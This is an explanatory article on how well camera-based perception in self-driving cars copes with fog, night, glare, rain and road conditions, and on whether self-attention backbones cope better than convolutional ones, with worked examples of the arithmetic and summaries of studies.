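# How well camera-based perception in self-driving systems copes with changes in light, weather and road condition, and whether attention-based models cope better

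## How camera-based driving systems work and what distribution shift is

A self-driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle using sensors and software. Nearly all have cameras, and some depend on them almost entirely. Perception is the part of the software that uses the images to work out what surrounds the vehicle. It consists mostly of neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train a network by running it on a large collection of example images and adjusting the weights step by step until its outputs match the right answers.

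A network that learns in this way tends to do well on images that resemble its training examples and less well on others. This is a problem for driving, because the same street looks very different at noon, at night, in fog and under snow. *On depth prediction for autonomous driving using self-supervised learning* (Boulahbal, 2023) describes a typical case, in which a network trained to label every pixel of a street scene using only daytime pictures could not label night scenes accurately.

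For most of the 2010s, image networks relied on an operation called convolution. Since about 2020, many designs have used self-attention instead of convolution or alongside it, and researchers have done many studies on whether self-attention copes better with changes in light, weather or road surface.

### Driver assistance and driverless systems

How much a camera error matters depends on who is driving. The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and its chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), puts the main division between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the system assists the driver, and the person behind the wheel is still driving, even with their feet off the pedals. A typical Level 2 feature keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels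 of Automation*, the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take control at any time.

From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while engaged. A Level 3 system may still ask the person to take over. A Level 4 system, such as a local driverless taxi, does not, but it works only under limited conditions. A Level 5 system can drive everywhere in all conditions. If fog hides a cyclist from the camera, a driverless taxi can rely only on its other sensors, whereas a Level 2 car has a human who is supposed to be watching the road too.

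The "limited conditions" are called the operational design domain, which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes as when and where a feature is designed to function. The maker sets these limits, and regulators increasingly want them documented. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft rules required makers to describe the domain's geographic limits, roads, traffic, weather and lighting.

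### From a camera frame to the brakes

A camera frame is stored as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first part of the network, called the backbone, turns this grid into a coarser one in which each cell holds a long list of numbers, called features, that summarise that part of the image. In DETR, an object detector that Carion, Massa and colleagues introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), the backbone typically shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 32 and puts 2,048 numbers in each cell. A frame of 1,280 by 960 pixels becomes a grid of 40 by 30 cells.

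Smaller networks, called heads, then use the features to produce the outputs the rest of the system needs. One head draws a box around the pedestrian and attaches a class and a confidence. Another labels every pixel as road, pavement, vehicle and so on, a task called segmentation. Others trace the lane markings or estimate distance. Distance is hard to estimate from a single camera because a small object nearby and a large one far away can look the same. In the standard tests that Boulahbal used, single-camera estimates were rescaled with laser measurements before scoring, so a good score does not mean that the camera alone had recovered distances in metres.

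Planning then uses the perceived objects, lanes and free space to choose a path and a speed, which here would presumably stop the car short of the pedestrian. Control turns that path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes this chain of separate modules as the classical design, and notes that it makes debugging easier and lets engineers replace one component without changing the others.

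An end-to-end system learns the whole mapping from sensor input to driving output, and is trained to optimise the final driving behaviour. In the simplest form, a network takes in pixels and outputs a steering angle. PilotNet, a convolutional network from 2016, learned to steer this way on real roads from recordings of human drivers. Other models also require information about the intended route. One example cited in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) is CIL, which maps an image, the vehicle's own measurements and a high-level command directly to an action.

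Most recent end-to-end systems output a path rather than a steering angle, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A separate controller can follow the path, and software can check it for collisions or for leaving the road before the vehicle moves. Many of these systems also produce recognisable intermediate outputs, such as object boxes and maps, so "end-to-end" no longer implies that the steps between camera and steering can't be inspected. When such a system fails in the rain, an engineer can see that a pedestrian's box has disappeared, whereas a network that outputs only steering shows just a wrong angle. In either design, perception errors can affect how the vehicle drives. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how features degraded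 by fog or image noise lead to errors in the planned path.

### Convolution and self-attention

Both operations build a new description of each spot in an image by mixing in information from other spots. They differ in how far away those other spots can be and in where the weights come from.

Convolution slides one small filter over the whole image. Zhao, Jia and Koltun (2020), in *Exploring Self-attention for Image Recognition*, write it as

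(F ∗ k)(p) = Σ F(s) k(t), summed over all s and t for which s + t = p.

F(s) is the image value at position s, k(t) is the filter weight at offset t, and p is the position whose new value is being computed. Training sets the filter weights, which then stay the same at every position and for every image. A convolutional network (CNN) stacks many layers of such filters. ResNet, the CNN family that appears most often in driving research, comes in versions such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, named for their number of layers.

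Suppose three neighbouring patches of a night scene show an oncoming car's left headlight, the dark gap between the lights, and the right headlight, and are represented by the numbers 10, 0 and 20. A filter with the weights ¼, ½, ¼ gives the first patch the new value ½ × 10 + ¼ × 0 = 5, counting the missing patch to its left as zero. The right headlight doesn't affect this value because it is two patches away and the filter reaches only one. A second layer would bring it into range.

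Self-attention lets every patch draw on every other patch at once. It is the central operation of the transformer, a type of network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for translating text in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

For each patch, the network computes three lists of numbers by multiplying the patch's features by three learned matrices. The query represents what to look for in other patches, the key is what queries are matched against, and the value is the content passed on. The tables Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per patch. The superscript T means that K's rows become columns, so QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of patches. To get each score, the network multiplies one patch's query by the other's key, number by number, and adds the results. Softmax turns each row of scores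 into positive weights that sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the row's total. Before this step, the scores are divided by √d, where d is the length of a query or key, to keep them moderate. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores in softmax would nearly stall training.

Suppose d = 4 for the same three patches. The query of the left headlight is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, 1, 0, 0) for the left headlight, (0, 0, 0, 0) for the gap and (1, 1, 1, 1) for the right headlight.

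- The scores are 2, 0 and 4, and after division by √4 = 2 they are 1, 0 and 2.
- Softmax gives e¹ = 2.72, e⁰ = 1 and e² = 7.39, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67.
- With 10, 0 and 20 as the values, the left headlight's new value is 0.24 × 10 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.67 × 20 ≈ 15.8.

Attention gave two thirds of the weight to the other headlight in a single step. It computes these weights separately for each image. If spray on the lens hides the right headlight, so that its key and value both fall to zero, the weights become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 and the result drops to 5.8. The convolution's result for the left headlight is still 5. Attention can use information from a distant part of the image, but damage there can also affect its result, so the arithmetic alone does not settle which operation should do better in bad weather.

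In practice, a layer runs several attention operations in parallel, each with its own matrices. The network also adds a code for each patch's position, because the attention formula doesn't depend on where a patch lies. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, has 196 patches and about 38,000 pairs. An image of 1,600 by 896 pixels, which is closer to what a car's camera produces, has 5,600 patches and about 31 million pairs. Driving models therefore often restrict which patches can interact.

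Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that a nearly unmodified transformer could classify images in this way. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and has very little built-in knowledge of pictures. A CNN is built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, whereas a ViT needs a lot of data to learn such spatial relations. When trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs, and without strong safeguards against overfitting, it was a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. When trained on 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat the best CNNs.

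That need for data is why pretraining comes up in almost every comparison. Pretraining means training on a large general image collection before training on the driving task. Engineers may then fine-tune the model, which means adjusting all its weights on driving images, or they may use a frozen backbone, which means leaving the backbone unchanged and training only the parts behind it. A vision foundation model is a very large pretrained image model, such as DINOv2 or CLIP, that people reuse for many tasks. When a ViT beats a CNN that had far less pretraining, we cannot tell whether the architecture or the pretraining was responsible.

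### Where the attention sits

Many driving models combine CNNs and transformers, so the two categories overlap. The survey *Transformers in Vision* (2021) lists three arrangements for object detectors: a transformer backbone with a conventional detection head, a convolutional backbone followed by a transformer, and transformers throughout.

DETR has a convolutional backbone, an ordinary ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, which produces a grid of features. A transformer then relates the cells of the grid to one another and outputs a fixed number of boxes, most of them marked "no object". Carion and colleagues found DETR about as accurate overall as Faster R-CNN, an older detector that used the same kinds of ResNet backbone, but better on large objects and worse on small ones. Although people reasonably call DETR a transformer detector, its attention layers receive only the features that the convolutions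 produce, so they cannot detect a pedestrian in the dark if those features contain no information about the pedestrian.

In other models the attention sits between the cameras and the heads. BEVFormer, from Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), combines six camera views into one map of the car's surroundings as seen from above. For each cell of the map, which stands for a patch of ground, the model calculates where points above that patch would appear in the cameras, samples the image features near those places and adds them up with attention weights. It does the same with its own map from a moment earlier. The image features come from a backbone such as ResNet-101, a CNN. Li and colleagues report better detection of objects with "low visibility", but they mean objects largely hidden behind others, not objects in fog.

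Guan and colleagues warn against classifying driving models by backbone, because two systems with the same kind of network can differ in their outputs, their training signal and the test behind their claims. Labelling the backbone is still useful when the question is only how well a model interprets a degraded image. Here, an attention-based model is one whose backbone uses self-attention. The versions of DETR and BEVFormer described above are not attention-based by this definition, so a good result for either in the rain would be evidence only about attention in the later stages.

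### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. The form that matters most for weather and light goes by the name covariate shift, and *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) defines it with two conditions:

p_train(X) ≠ p_test(X), and p_train(Y | X = x) = p_test(Y | X = x) for every x.

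Here X is the input, the camera image, and Y is the right answer, such as "pedestrian". How often each kind of image appears changes, but the right answer for any given image stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. Images like those in the training data are called in-distribution, and images unlike them are called out-of-distribution.

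A shift can lower a model's results even if its training data included every kind of image involved. Suppose a detector finds 95% of pedestrians in daylight and 70% in the dark. If 5% of the pedestrians in its training and test data appear in the dark, its overall detection rate on that data is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 70% = 93.75%. In a northern winter, with half of the pedestrians in the dark, the same detector's rate would be 82.5%.

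The definition also helps distinguish two problems that test results often combine. The first is appearance change. At dusk, a pedestrian may look darker and bluer than any in the training data but still be clearly visible, so a better model or more varied training could make detection possible. The second is information loss. In dense fog, the frame may be the same even grey whether or not anyone is standing there, so the best any model can do is estimate the probability of a pedestrian from how often pedestrians stand in such places. No backbone can recover the missing information from that frame alone, though earlier frames or other sensors might provide it. Real weather usually causes both problems, so a nearby pedestrian may look faded while a distant one is not visible at all.

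Hodge and colleagues stress that a system's operational design domain need not match what its networks have learned. The maker specifies the domain, but the training data and training process determine what the model can do, and gaps remain between the two. In their example, a car developed for Europe may fail to recognise a rare European traffic sign because the training images contained so few, even though the sign is within the car's domain, unlike a Chinese sign. Heavy snow can also be within the domain but rare in the training data, partly because, as Hodge and colleagues note, some data are too expensive or dangerous to collect.

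### Open loop and closed loop

Tests of driving models come in two basic forms. In an open-loop test, the model runs on recorded data, and its outputs don't affect what it sees next. Fang and colleagues ran open-loop tests of planners on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 drives of about 20 seconds each. They scored the planners on the distance between the proposed path and the path the recorded car took, and on collision rate. In a closed-loop test, on a real road or in a simulator, the model's outputs steer the vehicle and so affect what the camera sees next. Some tests fall between the two, such as NAVSIM, which simulates the car following the proposed path while the surrounding traffic moves as recorded.

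A small mistake can grow in closed loop. If glare makes the car drift half a metre to the right, the next frame shows the road from a position that the human drivers in the training data rarely took. This is a further distribution shift, caused by the model itself. Guan and colleagues describe how such errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. Open-loop tests cannot show errors compounding or the car recovering from them.

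They have another weakness that matters for weather. Guan and colleagues point out that a planner can score well on recorded drives by relying on the car's own speed and direction while making little use of the images. Fog would barely lower such a planner's score, so it would look robust only because it hardly used the images.

### Four scores

**mAP50** (mean average precision at 50% overlap) rates object detection from 0 to 1. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover, and a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap is at least 0.5. If the true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right, they share 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000 in total, so the overlap is 0.67 and the prediction is correct. At 40 pixels too far right, the overlap is 6,000 / 14,000 = 0.43, which is a miss.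 The predicted boxes are then ranked by the model's confidence, highest first. If a test contains four pedestrians and the ranked boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the share of boxes so far that were right is 1, 1 and ¾ at the three right boxes. The pedestrian the model never found counts as 0, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.69. mAP50 is the mean of the average precisions for all object classes.

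The term "mAP" can refer to measures other than mAP50. Carion and colleagues average over several overlap thresholds, and the nuScenes version that Li and colleagues use matches objects by the distance between their centres on the ground. Figures from different versions are therefore not directly comparable.

**mIoU** (mean intersection over union) applies the same overlap to pixel labels. In an image of 100 pixels, 90 of road and 10 of pedestrian, suppose a model labels half of the pedestrian as road and everything else correctly. The overlap is 90 / 95 = 0.95 for the road and 5 / 10 = 0.50 for the pedestrian, and their mean, the mIoU, is about 0.72. The plain percentage of correctly labelled pixels is 95%, which largely obscures the error on the pedestrian.

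**Expected calibration error** measures whether a model's confidence can be trusted. In the words of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, "80 should be correctly classified". The calculation sorts n predictions into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, and takes

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in a bin, acc the share of them that are right, and conf their average confidence. If 60 of 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 48 of those are right (0.80), while the other 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 22 are right (0.55), the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Zero would be perfect. Guo and colleagues found that the accurate, deep networks of 2017 were badly overconfident, though *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021)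 later found some newer families to be both accurate and well calibrated. For a car the practical point is that a detector which is wrong but unsure leaves the system a chance to slow down or lean on another sensor.

**Retention** is a model's score under shifted conditions divided by its score in clear ones. A detector whose mAP50 falls from 0.80 in clear weather to 0.56 in fog retains 70%. Another that falls from 0.60 to 0.48 retains 80% but still scores lower in fog, so retention is useful only alongside the raw scores.

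## What light, weather and the road surface do to the camera image

Separating appearance change from information loss in a real photograph requires knowing what was in the scene. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded Swiss roads in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, and recorded the same routes by day in clear weather. They selected 4,006 of the adverse images for labelling. Annotators first labelled each image by itself, leaving blank any pixel whose class they were not certain of. They then used the clear view of the same place and the surrounding video to fill in or correct the labels. A pixel whose label changed at this stage counts as "invalid", meaning that a person could not identify it from the one image.

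Invalid pixels account for only some network errors. Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+, a CNN, on each condition separately and scored it with a variant of mIoU that gives credit for marking invalid pixels as uncertain. If the network had marked them perfectly, its score would have risen from 59.2 to 67.1 out of 100 at night and from 68.7 to 73.1 in fog, but by only 1.5 points in rain and snow. Darkness therefore seems to destroy the most information, but even at night most of the shortfall came from areas a person could identify. These figures are only a rough guide to the physical limit, since a network may be able to use differences in brightness too faint for a person to see.

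### Fog

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight from elsewhere into it. *FogDrive*, a set of foggy scenes that Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) made in the open-source driving simulator CARLA, uses the standard formula for this, Koschmieder's law:

I = J t + A (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd).

J is the brightness the object would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance in metres, and β is the extinction coefficient, which is higher in denser fog. t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.

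Fog adds the same amount to two surfaces at the same distance, so the difference between them shrinks from J₁ − J₂ to (J₁ − J₂)t. At β = 0.03 per metre, an object at 50 m keeps e^(−1.5), or 22%, of its contrast. By convention, visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. This distance is ln(20)/β, or about 3/β, which gives 100 m at this fog density. The other two densities in *FogDrive*, 0.018 and 0.06 per metre, give about 165 m and 50 m. The 5% threshold represents the limit of human eyesight. The official definition of visibility, quoted in *Expressway visibility estimation based on image entropy* (2018), is the greatest distance at which a person can recognise a black object against the horizon sky by day.

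Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 40 on a scale of 0 to 255, the wall just behind has 120, and the fog has 200. At 50 m the camera records about 164 for the coat and 182 for the wall. Both are pale grey, but they are still 18 steps apart, so this is an appearance change. At 100 m they are about 4 steps apart, and at 150 m less than one. Rounding to whole steps can then erase the difference between the coat and the wall, and sensor noise will often hide it at shorter distances.

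Distant objects are also small in the image. The *FogDrive* cameras produce images that are 1,280 pixels wide and cover 100 degrees, so a pedestrian 1.7 m tall is only about 9 pixels high at 100 m. Sakaridis and colleagues found that people, riders and bicycles had their lowest scores in fog, and suggested that the cause was a combination of low contrast and low resolution.

Koschmieder's law in this simple form assumes that the fog is even and that every colour fades at the same rate. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) describes simulators that drop one of these assumptions, either by adding random patches or by giving red, green and blue different coefficients.

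How much another sensor helps depends on its type. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, also works less well in fog. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) reports that the range of four scanners in a fog chamber fell well below 25 m once visibility was under 40 m, even with a target that reflected 90% of the light. Fog affects radar much less because radar's wavelength, about 4 mm, is far larger than a fog droplet.

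### Night

Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reach a pixel during one exposure varies at random even when the scene does not change. If the average is N, the typical variation is √N. *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) derives from this that the signal-to-noise ratio can be no better than N/√N = √N. Real sensors add their own noise, but even a perfect sensor could not avoid this random variation, according to *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021).

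If a pixel collects 10,000 photons by day, the random variation in that count, or noise, is about 100. A coat that reflects 3% less light than its background sends 300 fewer photons, three times the noise. If the same pixel collects 100 photons at night, the coat sends only 3 fewer and the noise is 10, so a single pixel provides almost no evidence of the coat. Averaging over all the pixels a pedestrian covers reduces the noise. For a nearby pedestrian who covers 400 pixels, it falls to 0.5, and the difference of 3 is clear. For a distant pedestrian who covers 25 pixels, it falls only to 2, and a difference of 3 could easily be chance. The same darkness that only changes a near object's appearance can therefore cause an information loss for a far one.

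A longer exposure collects more photons, but anything that moves relative to the camera smears. *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (2022) describes exposure time as a way of trading noise against blur. When a car with a *FogDrive*-type camera travels at 50 km/h, a post 10 m ahead and 3 m to the side shifts by about 2 pixels during a 10-millisecond exposure and about 9 during a 40-millisecond one. The longer exposure doubles the signal-to-noise ratio, but a 10 cm wide post covers only 5 pixels, so the smear is wider than the post.

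### Low sun

A pixel can register only a limited amount of light. Above that limit it saturates, meaning that it records the maximum value however bright the light is. If a traffic light and the sky around it would measure 300 and 400 on a scale that ends at 255, the camera stores both as 255. A shorter exposure would make the two distinguishable but would bring the signal from shaded parts of the road closer to the noise level. Automotive cameras therefore often combine several exposures, which widens the range of brightness they can record but does not remove the limit.

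Strong light also scatters and reflects inside the lens, causing lens flare, which appears as streaks, spots and haze across the image. Small manufacturing faults and scratches from everyday use contribute to it, according to *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how emergency-vehicle lights affect driver-assistance cameras. *PaniCar* also notes that earlier work mostly measured flare's effect on image quality and seldom its effect on object detection.

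Some flare seems to change only how objects look in the image, without erasing them. In examples from *FlareX* (2025), a detector missed bicycles and motorcycles behind flare but found them after software had removed the flare. The software worked from the same image, so the image must have retained traces of the objects, unless the software filled in plausible shapes without them. *LightsOut* (2025) also reports better detection in areas that flare had covered, but its method worked poorly when the flare took up much of the image or the whole image was bright. The evidence from both papers is selected pictures rather than measured rates, and neither paper focuses on driving into a low sun.

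### Rain, spray and snow

Falling rain is often less of a problem than the water it leaves in front of the camera. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) points out that most rain and snow does not reduce visibility below 1 km, and that the worst losses of visibility come from sheets of water and mist, which depend on more than the rate of rainfall. For example, a car following a lorry on a wet motorway can still be in dense spray after the rain has stopped.

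Yang, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *ERF*, filmed from behind a car's windscreen in Singapore and matched the footage to readings from nearby weather stations. Light rain, under 2.5 mm an hour, wet the road and left a few drops on the glass. In heavy rain, from 7.6 to 50 mm an hour, the drops were larger and denser but kept clear edges, and the streaks in the air merged into a veil that thickened with distance, much as fog does. The wipers spread the drops into a thin film that blurred the view. In violent rain, above 50 mm an hour, the drops ran together into flowing water of uneven thickness, which bent the light differently from place to place. Just before a wiper stroke, the road, pavement, fence and buildings were indistinguishable. Even just after it, the view was blurred and new drops were landing.

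How long an obstruction lasts matters as much as how much it hides. A raindrop or snowflake in the air has moved by the next frame, so a model that uses several frames may still have a view of what was behind it. Yang and colleagues' annotators used neighbouring frames to label scenes they could not make out from a single image. Mud, ice or packed snow on the lens covers the same part of every frame until something cleans it off, so earlier frames are of little use. A partly transparent smear may only blur the scene behind it, whereas an opaque patch hides it.

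### The road surface

Road conditions can change the image even in perfect visibility. Wet asphalt reflects headlights and buildings, and bright reflections can be hard to tell from lane markings. Snow can cover the markings, so a model has to infer the lane from kerbs, wheel tracks and other vehicles. Sakaridis and colleagues found that DeepLabv3+ scored lowest on both road and pavement in snow, which they attributed to the two looking alike when covered. The score for pavement was 70.9 in snow, compared with 75.9 to 77.4 in the other conditions. Wear changes the appearance of markings while some paint remains, but the information is lost once the paint has gone. Mud also covers markings, and standing water can hide a deep pothole under a flat surface.

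The road surface also determines how well the tyres grip. Engineers describe grip with the friction coefficient μ, the largest horizontal force the tyres can pass to the road divided by the weight on them. A camera cannot measure friction directly, and ice can look much like water. When a car is driving gently, even on ice, its other sensors give little warning of low friction, because friction is observable only at the limit of the tyres' grip (*Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, 2026).

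Synthetic test videos usually leave out the road surface's effect on how the car moves. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *muSync-GS* that existing software can add snow to a recorded drive while the car still moves as it did on the dry road. Their system uses one description of the surface, such as water depth or snow cover, to control both how the road looks and how the car brakes. In five weather cases not used for tuning, its stopping distances differed by an average of 0.14 m from those of CarSim, a vehicle simulator. The comparison did not include a real car braking on snow.

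### Stopping distance and fog

On a level road, a car travelling at speed v with a reaction time r needs a distance of

D = v r + v² / (2 g μ)

to stop, where g is 9.81 m/s². The second term is the braking distance in the Danish road standards that Trafitec's *Braking distance, friction and behaviour* (2024) describes, which also add the slope of the road to μ. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, a reaction time of one second uses up 27.8 m before the brakes act. The friction values in the table come from *Investigating Value of Curriculum Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2021). The last two columns apply the fog law to an object at exactly the distance the car needs to stop.

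| Road | Friction μ | Braking distance | Stopping distance | Contrast left, 165 m visibility | Contrast left, 100 m visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.80 | 49 m | 77 m | 25% | 10% |
| Wet | 0.40 | 98 m | 126 m | 10% | 2% |
| Snowy | 0.28 | 140 m | 168 m | 5% | 0.6% |

With 100 m of visibility, a car on a dry road can just about stop for an object that comes into view 100 m ahead, but it would have to slow to about 88 km/h on a wet road or 75 km/h on snow to stop in the same distance. These speeds assume that the detector can pick out objects with as little as 5% contrast. If it needs 22%, it detects the object only at 50 m, and the safe speeds fall to about 76 km/h on a dry road, 59 km/h on a wet one and 51 km/h on snow.

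The friction values are uncertain. Chen and colleagues use 0.82 for a dry road, 0.34 for a flooded one and 0.24 for full snow cover, which would lengthen the last two stopping distances to 143 m and 192 m. Müller and Müller, in *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests*, collected 2,080 measurements from emergency stops on roads around Berlin. Values ranged from 0.66 to 1.05 on dry asphalt and from 0.5 to 1.05 across dry, moist and wet roads, so 0.4 may be too low for a wet road and good tyres, but even at 0.5 the car would need 106 m to stop. Wallman and Åström, in *Friction measurement methods and the correlation between road friction and traffic safety*, warn that figures from different countries are hard to compare because they come from different instruments.

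### A test based on stopping at a sign

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, February 2026) reports work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that tested whether object detectors could recognise a stop sign while the car still had room to stop. Its formula for stopping distance is the one above with rounded constants. At 30 miles an hour (48 km/h) with a one-second reaction time, the formula gives 25.84 m on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.75) and 50.72 m on wet asphalt (0.25).

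Vassilev and colleagues ran five detectors on the same images: YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, from a family of fast detectors; DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone and with a ResNet-101 backbone; and RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR. All five had been trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. At each distance, they averaged the five confidences for "stop sign", counting any below 0.20 as zero, and used the spread between the detectors as a measure of uncertainty. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign, and then stay at or above 0.75.

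The first set of tests in CARLA had 972 scenarios, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four conditions for the sign, from fully visible to heavily obscured. Another 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather, further obstructions and altered signs. Fog and a low sun angle, including night, had the most effect. Vassilev and colleagues say a significant portion of the runs went well, but they give no pass rate.

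The detailed cases show how late a sign could be recognised. In clear weather, with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, the average was close to zero at 25.55 m and passed 0.75 only below 13.55 m. At 30 miles an hour the car travels 13.4 m during the one-second reaction time, so it would reach the sign at about the time it began to brake. The average passed 0.75 at about 12.55 m with the same ambulance on a rainy night, and at 11 to 12 m with cloud, rain, fog and darkness together. In these examples the ambulance caused most of the delay, and the weather added only a metre or two.

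The test was lenient in rain because every simulated run used the dry-road distance, even in heavy rain. A rainy run could therefore pass although the car would have needed about twice that distance to stop. The wet-road figure of 50.72 m appears only as a worked example. The test was strict when one detector missed the sign, because the other four then needed an average confidence of 0.94 to bring the overall average to 0.75. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA's weather is simplified and that its cameras show little motion blur. The results do not help to compare convolutional and self-attention backbones, because the study pooled the detectors and both DETR versions have convolutional backbones.

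They also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 miles an hour, the average confidence was high from about 28 m to 12 m, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 m, and recovered by 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. At 25 miles an hour, it stayed near zero until the car was 19 m away, the stopping distance at that speed, and passed 0.75 only at about 13 m. Such failures therefore happen outside a simulator too, but in these two drives a person blocking the view caused them, not the weather.

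### How failures reach the rest of the system

The most obvious failure is a missed object. If perception outputs no box for a cyclist, the planner treats the space as free. A detection that comes too late for the car to stop does similar harm, even though a test that scores each frame separately would count many of the later frames as correct. Degraded images can also produce false objects. For example, a detector may classify headlights reflected in a wet road as a second vehicle, and the car may then brake hard unnecessarily.

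A system can also locate an object correctly in the image but misjudge its distance. On a flat road, one cue to distance is how far below the horizon the object touches the ground. For a camera like *FogDrive*'s, mounted 1.5 m above the road, a car 50 m ahead touches the ground 16 pixels below the horizon. If spray hides the lowest 3 pixels of the car, the same calculation gives a distance of 61 m.

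Flicker means the system detects an object in some frames and loses it in others, as in the drop from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 miles an hour. Software that tracks objects over time can fill a short gap, but a longer gap may make the system release the brakes.

Networks make some errors with high confidence, and their own scores are a poor way to detect them. DeepLabv3+ scored 67.8 over all conditions when Sakaridis and colleagues used its softmax scores as its confidence, and 70.0 when they treated every pixel as certain. Comparing several models can also miss an error. In the drive at 25 miles an hour, Vassilev and colleagues found almost no disagreement among the five detectors at the stopping distance, because all of them had missed the sign.

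## Whether attention should help, in theory and on ordinary photographs

Sensor noise, faded contrast and snow on a surface change the fine detail of an image more than its overall layout. Many researchers have argued that self-attention should therefore cope with these changes better than convolution. Their arguments concern how far attention reaches, how it sets its weights, how it smooths an image, and the kind of features a network learns with it.

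### Context from the whole image

Attention processes all patches of an image together, so when spray half hides a lorry, a ViT can combine information from the visible part with information from the road and traffic around it. Rahman and Lee (2023), in *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model*, summarise early studies that found transformers more robust than CNNs, including one by Naseer and colleagues in which ViTs coped well with severe occlusion.

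Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, tested whether attention helps because of its long reach. They trained ViTs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and limited attention to neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 positions instead of the full 8 by 8 grid. The 5 by 5 version made fewer errors than the full-grid version. The 3 by 3 version did about as well as the 5 by 5 on clean images but clearly worse on corrupted ones. Some context therefore helped, but extending attention to the whole image did not help further. The best reach could differ for a car's camera, whose images are far larger.

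### Weights that depend on the image

Park and Kim attribute the benefit to attention computing its weights from the image. They point to MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between positions with fixed weights and performs worse than ViTs. Weights that depend on the image could reduce the influence of a damaged region. In the earlier headlight example, hiding the right headlight lowered its weight from 0.67 to 0.21. But the network computes these weights from the same degraded image, and if its training images contained no spray, it was not trained to give spray a low weight.

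*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) suggests that the pattern of attention matters less than the features it combines. Ponnock trained small ViTs on 100 ImageNet classes. Some started from random weights and learned to reproduce the attention weights of a pretrained "teacher" ViT. Others started with all of the teacher's weights and could change them. The first group's attention ended up 97 times closer to the teacher's, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, but these models retained less of their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image. In two of three runs, completing the planned training nearly closed this gap, although the attention hardly changed. Adding a penalty that made different patches attend to different places had no detectable effect on robustness. The experiment included no CNN, so it cannot show which architecture is better.

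### Smoothing

Attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so the result is always an average, and averaging reduces random noise. If each patch has independent noise of typical size σ and the weights wᵢ are fixed, the noise in the average is

σ × √(Σ wᵢ²).

The weights 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67 from the headlight example reduce the noise to 0.72σ, and nine equal weights would reduce it to a third of σ. A convolution's weights can also be negative. For example, the weights −1, 2, −1 bring out edges by subtracting a patch's neighbours from it, but they increase the noise to about 2.4σ.

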